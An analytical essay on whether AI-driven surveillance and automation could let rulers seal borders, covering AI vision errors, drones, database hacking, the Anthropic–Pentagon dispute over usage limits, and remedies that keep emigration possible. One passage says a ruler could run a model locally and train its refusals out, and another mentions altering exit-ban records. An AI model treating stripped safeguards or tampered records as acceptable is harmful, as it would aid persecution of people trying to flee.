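AI models still make odd mistakes with pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but on average they answered all four variants correctly four times each in only 85.8% of the families. About 73% of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The models misjudged positions and directions, miscounted things, and repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects. Extra reasoning time did little to help on visual tasks, raising one Google model's reliability score by only 3 points, compared with 42 points on mathematical tasks.

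Models from different companies also tended to fail in the same places. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but did much better on the other three. A ruler who buys recognition software from three suppliers as independent checks may therefore find that all three miss the same man under a wet blanket. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, found consistent weaknesses on easy tasks as well.

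These results suggest that software will have blind spots that are hard to guess in advance, and that a method which exploits one may work at every camera until somebody fixes the flaw. They don't show that software is worse than a guard. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, which makes their test unusually hard for models. A single human volunteer answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had removed those that people found difficult. Detecting a person at a border is also easier than counting overlapping keys on a ring, because the camera takes hundreds of pictures of him as he moves. South Korean guards have missed people whom their cameras recorded several times.

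An automated border still needs people to tighten the screws, set the clocks and decide what counts as an alarm. South Korea's sensor fence failed because of errors in such tasks. Hanson says that lazy, corrupt or rebellious enforcers can help rebels, and so can a technician who reports a repair he never made. Automation reduces the number of people involved but increases the damage each can do. One clerk, for example, could clear a name at every crossing.

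The commanders may be misinformed as well. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) argues that authoritarian governments struggle to produce good data because officials manipulate any figure that affects their careers. Machine learning trained on those figures repeats the errors, and there is little open criticism to correct them. A camera could have exposed the North Korean soldiers' fake concrete wall, but whoever controlled the camera could have pointed it elsewhere. The Chinese police in Jilin, who score points for a high repatriation rate, have a reason to leave difficult cases out of the count. But a ruler can tolerate a lot of bad data if the errors mostly stop people who would otherwise be allowed to leave.

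**Hacking.** A database that can stop ten million people from leaving is a valuable target for hackers. In 2021 the Cyber Partisans, a group of Belarusian hackers, said they had copied their country's passport database. Copying records doesn't get anyone across a border, but a hacker who could change them might delete a person's exit ban, and the border officer would see nothing wrong. The state could catch the deletion by keeping separate copies of the database and comparing them, unless the hacker changed every copy. Most people who want to leave can't hack a database, so they would depend on exile groups or foreign governments, which might choose to help only a few people they found useful.

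**AI help for those escaping.** The same models that police use to read messages can help people escape by planning a route, checking satellite pictures for gaps between guard posts, or coaching them for an airport interview. North Koreans, who need this help most, are the least likely to get it. Ord notes that technology has also given rebels new tools, such as encrypted messages. New Lines Magazine argues that repressive governments only appear weak in the digital age, since they still control the police, courts and army. The government does seem to have the advantage over people trying to escape, because it can test its system every day and learn from each failure, while a family usually gets one attempt. Anyone who asks an online chatbot about the border also leaves a record. A model that runs offline on a phone avoids this, but the state can search phones and ban the model.

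**Trade and travel.** The easiest gap to close would be the one that most people use in China and Russia, since officials could just stop letting them travel. They don't, because that would be ruinous. Hanson argues that totalitarian control harms a regime in many such ways, and that regimes which accept the harm tend to lose to outside competitors. That may be true over a century, but North Korea has suffered terribly from its isolation and the same family still rules it. Hanson makes an exception for a world government, since it would have no competitors. Its people would also have no other country to flee to.

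Automation could also weaken a ruler's reason to let skilled people travel. A ruler who lets engineers attend conferences abroad because he needs what they learn would lose less by keeping them at home if AI systems did the engineering. He would also need their labour less, so he might open the border, but only if labour was his sole reason for keeping people in.

### What exists, what is near and what is conjecture

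States already use exit-ban databases, face recognition at airports and in city streets, sensor fences, and remote guns with a human operator. Weapons that kill without an operator, such as the SM-70 of 1970, are even older. Arresting someone is much harder for a machine than killing him, because to arrest a man in a forest it has to reach him, hold him and bring him back alive. A regime with a shoot order doesn't need to do this, so it could automate its border sooner than a government that wants prisoners.

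The drones used in Ukraine are the best current test of how well machines can watch a strip of land. Small drones hunt for soldiers over a zone many kilometres deep along the front, and Ukrainian officials have attributed most casualties there to them. Even so, Russian soldiers have repeatedly got through in ones and twos, especially in fog. Many died in the attempt, and the survivors had an army's support, so a family with children would do worse. But the drones also need human pilots, frequent battery changes, and whole units to repair and supply them. Both armies accept that effort along a front, but few states could keep it up for decades along a quiet border.

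Ground robots are further behind. Factories have begun to use humanoid robots for narrow, repetitive jobs, and American officials tested four-legged robots for border patrols in 2022. Chasing a person down a wet slope at night is much harder, though robots are improving quickly.

The next step is probably software that combines these pieces. It would recognise people on every camera along a border, send a drone to look at each alarm, and search a whole population's messages for signs of planning. Each part exists in some form, but it is unclear whether they would work together reliably for years. South Korea's plans give a rough idea of how quickly this might happen. The country is rich, technically capable and short of soldiers, yet it intends to still have more than a quarter of its guard-post troops in place in 2040.

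A border that operates without people is conjecture. Machines would have to repair other machines, resist hacking, investigate their own failures and keep obeying the ruler throughout. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but it would require far more than adding cameras to a fence.

Estimates of long-term totalitarian control don't help much in judging whether a dictator could seal his own border for thirty years, a far easier task. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1% over roughly the next century, though it stresses the uncertainty of this estimate. Its scenario requires a regime to dominate much of the world and then survive for centuries or longer.

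### Would developers' refusals hold?

A ruler who cannot build good AI must get it from a supplier, who might refuse. The clearest test so far took place in the United States, which is not a totalitarian state. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon excluded the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also enforced these limits through safeguards built into the models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

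On 26 February 2026 Amodei refused to drop the limits. According to his statement, officials had threatened to remove Claude from their systems, to label the company a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop the limits. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since officials would be treating Claude as both dangerous and essential.

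Amodei's refusal had limits. He objected to domestic surveillance on principle but supported lawful foreign intelligence work. He did not permanently rule out fully autonomous weapons, but said that current AI was not reliable enough for them and that proper oversight did not yet exist. He offered to help with research to improve reliability and promised a smooth handover if the Pentagon chose another supplier.

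The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "human responsibility for the use of force", which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* describes as closer to existing Pentagon policy than to Anthropic's ban. The deal also limited classified use to cloud networks, which would make it harder to put the models inside a weapon. More than 100 Google workers had asked their company for limits like Anthropic's. On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, as Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*.

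In August a federal judge ruled for Anthropic in one case, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

Anthropic kept to its refusal, but the government soon had other suppliers. That does not mean the government has used their models for mass surveillance or for weapons that choose their own targets. One company's refusal can delay a use and draw attention to it. But a government would be denied the technology only if every capable supplier refused, including those that had just seen a competitor lose a contract for refusing.

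A totalitarian ruler would find it easier to make a company in his own country comply. Anthropic could sue, publish its reasons and keep selling to everyone else, but a company in Pyongyang could do none of these things. Foreign companies can refuse more safely, and Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But China has strong AI companies, and anyone can download capable models that their developers no longer control. Much of the work at a border, such as matching passports to a list, doesn't need an advanced model.

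The last possibility is that the model refuses to help, as a border guard might miss on purpose. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems not to assist in coups, and a developer could also train a model not to help hunt people who are trying to leave. This would work best while the developer still controlled the model. According to SiliconANGLE, the Pentagon argued in court that Anthropic's supposed "backdoor access" to its technology after deployment was a danger, but the judge rejected the argument. A dictator with the same worry would not need a judge to agree with him. He could insist on a copy that ran on his own computers, then have his engineers train the refusals out of it.

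## What subjects lose if no one can leave

A foreign army or a revolt might save people from a cruel ruler, but both are rare. People can leave without waiting for either, and a sealed border would take that protection away.

### The argument in steps

The argument concerns a multipolar world, in which several powers hold advanced AI and none dominates the rest. Each ruler controls a domain, meaning a territory and the people who live there.

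1. Several powers may coexist for a long time. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users in January 2026 put the chance of a multipolar outcome at 74%.

2. These powers may stop one another from expanding, but they seldom fight to protect a rival's subjects. War is costly, nuclear weapons make it more so, and governments generally respect one another's sovereignty. North Korea's economy is worth only about $30 billion a year, yet no state has invaded it to close its prison camps.

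3. The subjects may be unable to remove the ruler themselves. Stalin and Mao both held power until they died, and AI would make it easier to find and crush opponents.

4. Somebody who leaves needs neither an invasion nor a revolt. He needs a way across the border and a country that will take him.

5. If the ruler seals the border, he can do as he likes to the people inside, and they cannot get away.

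Foreign armies overthrew Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, but both regimes had attacked their neighbours. A ruler who is cruel only at home gives other powers much less reason to fight him.

### Who discusses exit, and who supplies a premise

Ilya Somin, a law professor, writes most directly about exit. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he opposes a world government partly because "there will be nowhere else to go" if it becomes oppressive. He thinks moving gives an ordinary person more power than voting, because one vote almost never decides an election, while someone who moves gets a different government.

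Somin also warns that small risks add up. He says that if a democratic world government had a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, the chance over a century would be 37%. But 37% is the chance that democracy would survive. The chance of dictatorship would be about 63%, so he understates the risk.

A person behind a sealed border is in much the same position as a subject of Somin's world state, because other countries are no use to someone who cannot reach them. A larger territory would not solve the problem. Sharp imagines Canada absorbing the United States and then banning emigration. Canadians could live in far more places than before, but he thinks the ban would be, in one respect, as wrong as a ban in Canada alone, because they still could not leave their own state.

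The economist Bryan Caplan offers a different premise, that totalitarian states tend to soften while freer states exist beside them. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) considers whether such a regime could last indefinitely. In an extract he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China relaxed after Mao. To last, a regime needs successors as committed as its founders, but to keep up with freer rivals, it has to expose them to outside influences that weaken their commitment. Caplan therefore fears a world government, and any technology that solves the problem of succession.

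The extract does not mention emigration. Caplan's mechanism depends on officials seeing how people live in other countries, and a ruler could still send officials abroad while barring everyone else from leaving. It is also unclear how much outside influence softened communist rule. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, one participant suggests that later communist leaders lost their nerve partly because they could see Western prosperity. The reply attributes much of this change to how people win power struggles inside dictatorships.

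The argument is most worrying when the ruler is malevolent, meaning that he wants some people to suffer and does not merely accept their suffering in pursuit of other goals. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that such people reach power. Hitler, for example, had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he repeatedly watched a film of the hangings. The paper uses "malevolent" more broadly, to cover narcissists, psychopaths and manipulators as well as sadists. It warns that advanced technology could let a sadist in power cause suffering on an unprecedented scale.

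That warning does not depend on whether people can leave. The worst case in the paper is a dictator who controls the whole Earth, with nobody left to restrain him. In a multipolar world, other powers would remain, but they might do nothing. Althaus and Baumann concede that historians may look harder for cruel personalities in leaders who caused great harm.

Fanatics may want suffering for a different reason. *David Althaus's Shortform* points out that they may think it morally good to make "wrongdoers" suffer, and may count most of humanity as wrongdoers. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 passed its quality checks. Depending on the country, 11% to 25% of those who passed wanted someone to create a hell, and also said in other answers that punishment should last forever and that at least 1% of people deserved it.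 Because the respondents were recruited online and answered strange questions quickly, the results are weak evidence of what anyone would do with real power.

The essay also notes briefly that people who can choose mostly move towards freer societies, but that the most oppressive regimes have stopped people from leaving at all, and later regimes could copy them.

### Does the chance of leaving restrain a ruler?

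Somin argues that competing for workers and investment gives governments a reason to govern better. This is plausible for ordinary governments, but the closed countries offer little support for it. East Germany and Eritrea both found it easier to punish people for leaving than to give them reasons to stay. East Germany built a wall after losing roughly 15% of its population. Eritrea still conscripts its people indefinitely, though at least a tenth of them have left.

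The clearest concessions were small and went to individuals. East German officials sometimes offered people who had applied to emigrate a better flat or job if they withdrew their applications, which officials would have been unlikely to do if nobody could leave. Across autocracies, harsher repression goes with tighter borders, but this does not show that open borders make rulers milder, because a ruler who becomes more repressive may close the border as part of the same policy.

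The threat of emigration would restrain a malevolent ruler least. An ordinary dictator who is losing doctors can pay them more. A ruler who wants certain people to suffer cannot keep them by treating them well, because that would defeat his purpose. Leaving could save his victims, but the threat to leave would give them almost no bargaining power over him.

The case for exit therefore rests mainly on the people it rescues and what they can tell others. Exit's effect on how rulers treat those who stay is uncertain, and probably weakest under the worst rulers.

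### Three objections

Most victims of the worst regimes never had a realistic chance to leave. In 2009, the peak year in the figures above, about one North Korean in 9,000 reached the South. Prisoners, small children and the very old mostly could not have tried. Sealing the border makes no difference to someone already in a camp, because the camp has its own fence.

Although exit cannot protect everyone, people often leave before the worst happens to them, and closing the border removes that chance for everyone not yet in a camp. More than half of Germany's Jews emigrated after 1933, and most of those who got beyond the reach of the German army survived. People who would never leave may also lose something. Sharp argues that a right to emigrate makes unequal power less objectionable, even for those who choose to stay, because they could escape it.

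Another objection is that emigration weakens the opposition, because people who would fight if they had to stay can leave instead. East Germany let some discontented citizens leave for this reason, though in 1989 the exodus helped start the protests that brought down the government.

The objection is strongest where the opposition could win. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites research showing that peaceful protest has brought down many governments, but says that none of the most totalitarian regimes fell this way. If a regime can read everyone's messages and does not need soldiers who might refuse to fire, opponents who are kept inside will probably end up in prison more often than they start a revolution. It would also be hard to justify trapping people under a cruel ruler so that they might someday overthrow him. Nor would sealing the border guarantee that the opposition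 stayed, because the ruler could still expel anyone he found troublesome.

Finally, escaping a state helps only if another state admits the person. In July 1938, delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss refugees from Germany and Austria, but almost none of their governments agreed to take many more. Many Jews who could have left Germany then had nowhere to go.

This is a good reason to care about admission as well as exit, but free countries can change their admission rules quickly. In March 2022, the European Union gave Ukrainians the right to live and work there about a week after Russia's full-scale invasion began. It could not have done anything similar for people whose own ruler had locked them in. If every other power refused refugees permanently, however, a sealed border would take away very little.

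### If machines do the work

Rulers have often closed borders to keep workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI systems and robots could do their jobs, a ruler would lose an economic reason to keep these people. He might let them leave, or even expel them to save the cost of feeding them. That would make rulers less likely to seal the border, at least if they think mainly about money.

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) does not discuss emigration, but its argument about labour bears on this motive. Even if AI did every job better, people might still earn good wages because AI systems would be busy with more valuable work. A ruler would then still have workers worth keeping. But if AI ran short of something people also need to live, such as energy or land, the ruler would gain by getting rid of people.

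The second concerns revenue. The paper disputes the fear that governments funded by taxes on AI would stop caring about their citizens. It rejects the usual comparison with oil states because an oil state owns the oil and needs few people to extract it. Where private citizens own the AI, the government still needs them to run it and pay tax.

That is reassuring in a democracy with private companies, but not where the ruler owns the data centres, because he would be in much the same position as the ruler of an oil state. Sitaula found that autocracies with more income from oil and other fuels tend to have tighter emigration controls, perhaps because they need remittances less. AI could therefore remove a reason to open the border, the need for remittances, as well as a reason to close it.

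The table gives the likely effect of automation on each motive. These estimates are judgements based on the cases and arguments above, since no state has yet replaced most of its workers.

| Motive | Policy it favours | Likely effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping workers and taxpayers | Closed border | Weaker, unless human work stays valuable |
| Keeping soldiers | Closed border | Weaker |
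| Hiding secrets and abuses | Closed border | Much the same, since every victim is a possible witness |
| Making people obey an ideology | Closed border | Much the same |
| Having people to hurt | Closed border | Much the same, and holding them becomes cheaper |
| Earning remittances | Open border | Weaker |
| Getting rid of opponents | Selective exit | Weaker if surveillance can control them at home |
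| Saving food, land or energy | Expulsion | Stronger if these are scarce |

Obedience deserves more attention in this debate. *The totalitarian threat* opens by saying that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed over 100 million civilians, but needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. They used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A ruler with that aim would still want obedient subjects even if robots could do their work more cheaply.

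A ruler who hates a group may hold its members or drive them out, and Nazi Germany did both. In the 1930s it pressed Jews to emigrate and took much of their property as they left. In October 1941, when German forces were already murdering Jews in the occupied Soviet Union, it forbade them to leave. Someone who could have bought his way out in 1938 might have been unable to leave three years later under the same ruler.

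Automation would probably lead some rulers to open their borders, while those who kept them closed would more often do so for secrecy, obedience or cruelty. Fewer people might then be trapped, but those who were would be in more danger. It would therefore be unwise to rely on rulers letting people leave because they have no economic use for them.

### What could keep a way out open

**Guaranteed admission.** A state can promise to accept anyone who escapes from a particular country, as West Germany did for East Germans and South Korea does for North Koreans. The state needs no international agreement to do this, and its own courts can enforce the promise. Sharp argues that the right to emigrate creates duties for other states too, though he accepts that a single state may have good reasons not to admit everybody.

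*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* proposes that democracies admit more skilled migrants, which would strengthen them and weaken their authoritarian rivals. That would mainly help people with useful qualifications, who are not necessarily the ones in most danger. A promise to admit everyone would protect more people, but a ruler could exploit it by expelling those he didn't want, as Cuba did during the Mariel boatlift. It could also give him a reason to close the border sooner. East Germany built the Wall partly because its citizens were guaranteed a home in West Germany. Nobody can use the promise once the border is sealed, so it works only if something else keeps people able to leave.

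A government can make trade conditional on free emigration by taxing or blocking imports from countries that hold their people in, and its own customs officers can enforce the rule. Soviet emigration figures give little reason to think the Jackson–Vanik amendment, the best-known attempt, worked for long. Still, a condition about emigration is easier to check than a general demand for democracy, because foreign consulates can count how many people arrive and ask them who was refused permission to leave.

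Such pressure would work only if the ruler needed the trade and could not get it elsewhere. Somin thinks a few like-minded major powers can solve many world problems together, because each knows the arrangement may collapse if it cheats. But in a multipolar world, the ruler with the closed border might be one of the major powers or have one as an ally. An economy run largely by AI might also need less from abroad.

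Governments could ban their companies from selling cameras, recognition software or advanced chips to a state that uses them to trap people. Customs officials and export regulators in the supplying countries would have to enforce the ban. A ban would do little about passport databases, which run on ordinary computers, and China can supply its own cameras. Chips are a better target because few companies make the best ones, and a program needs many of them to read an entire population's messages.

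*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* favours chip controls for a broader reason, to keep fanatical regimes from acquiring powerful AI. It compares them with uranium controls, which slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not stop it, and accepts that they may push a rival to develop its own industry. Delaying a completely sealed border would still be worth something, because a ten-year delay would give some families time to escape.

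Governments could agree on a right to leave before any of them can seal a border completely. Other governments would have more bargaining power then, because a ruler might still need foreign trade and chips. But most states have already signed such an agreement, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and East Germany kept shooting people who tried to leave after ratifying it.

A new agreement would need a way to check whether people could really leave, and a penalty if they could not. It might let foreign consulates inside the country accept applications and interview people in private. It might also require the government to open its border data to inspectors, so they could see who had been stopped. Even then, threats to relatives could keep someone from applying, and a ruler could expel the inspectors once he no longer needed anything from the countries that sent them.

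*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* proposes a universal law for the distant future against deliberately inflicting extreme suffering on anyone against their will, but leaves enforcement to later work. It also warns that any system giving each group full control of its own territory could leave fanatics free to do as they liked there. Goldstein and Salib imagine a future civilisation in which distant planets largely govern themselves under a few basic rules for peaceful relations. Those rules do not include a right to leave, but it would be a natural addition, since people could use it without outsiders having to run the planet.

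Somebody would still have to enforce it against a ruler who refused. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests one possible enforcer, the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If that project then improved its systems fast enough, it might become so powerful that it was in effect a world government. Such a government could probably force any border open.

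The same note recommends giving countries outside the project major benefits and credible assurances that it will not violate their sovereignty, because otherwise they might attack it or steal its technology. An unconditional assurance would protect a ruler who sealed his border. Making the assurance depend on people being able to leave would protect his subjects better but reassure him less. Forethought presents these recommendations as tentative, and they matter only if AI progress is very fast and concentrated in one project.

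Relying on such an enforcer would also bring back the problem that worries Somin. A government strong enough to open every border might itself become oppressive, and people who had escaped a local ruler would have no way to escape that government. A group of powers would be safer, because refugees from one could go to another, but it would be less able to make any one of them open its border.
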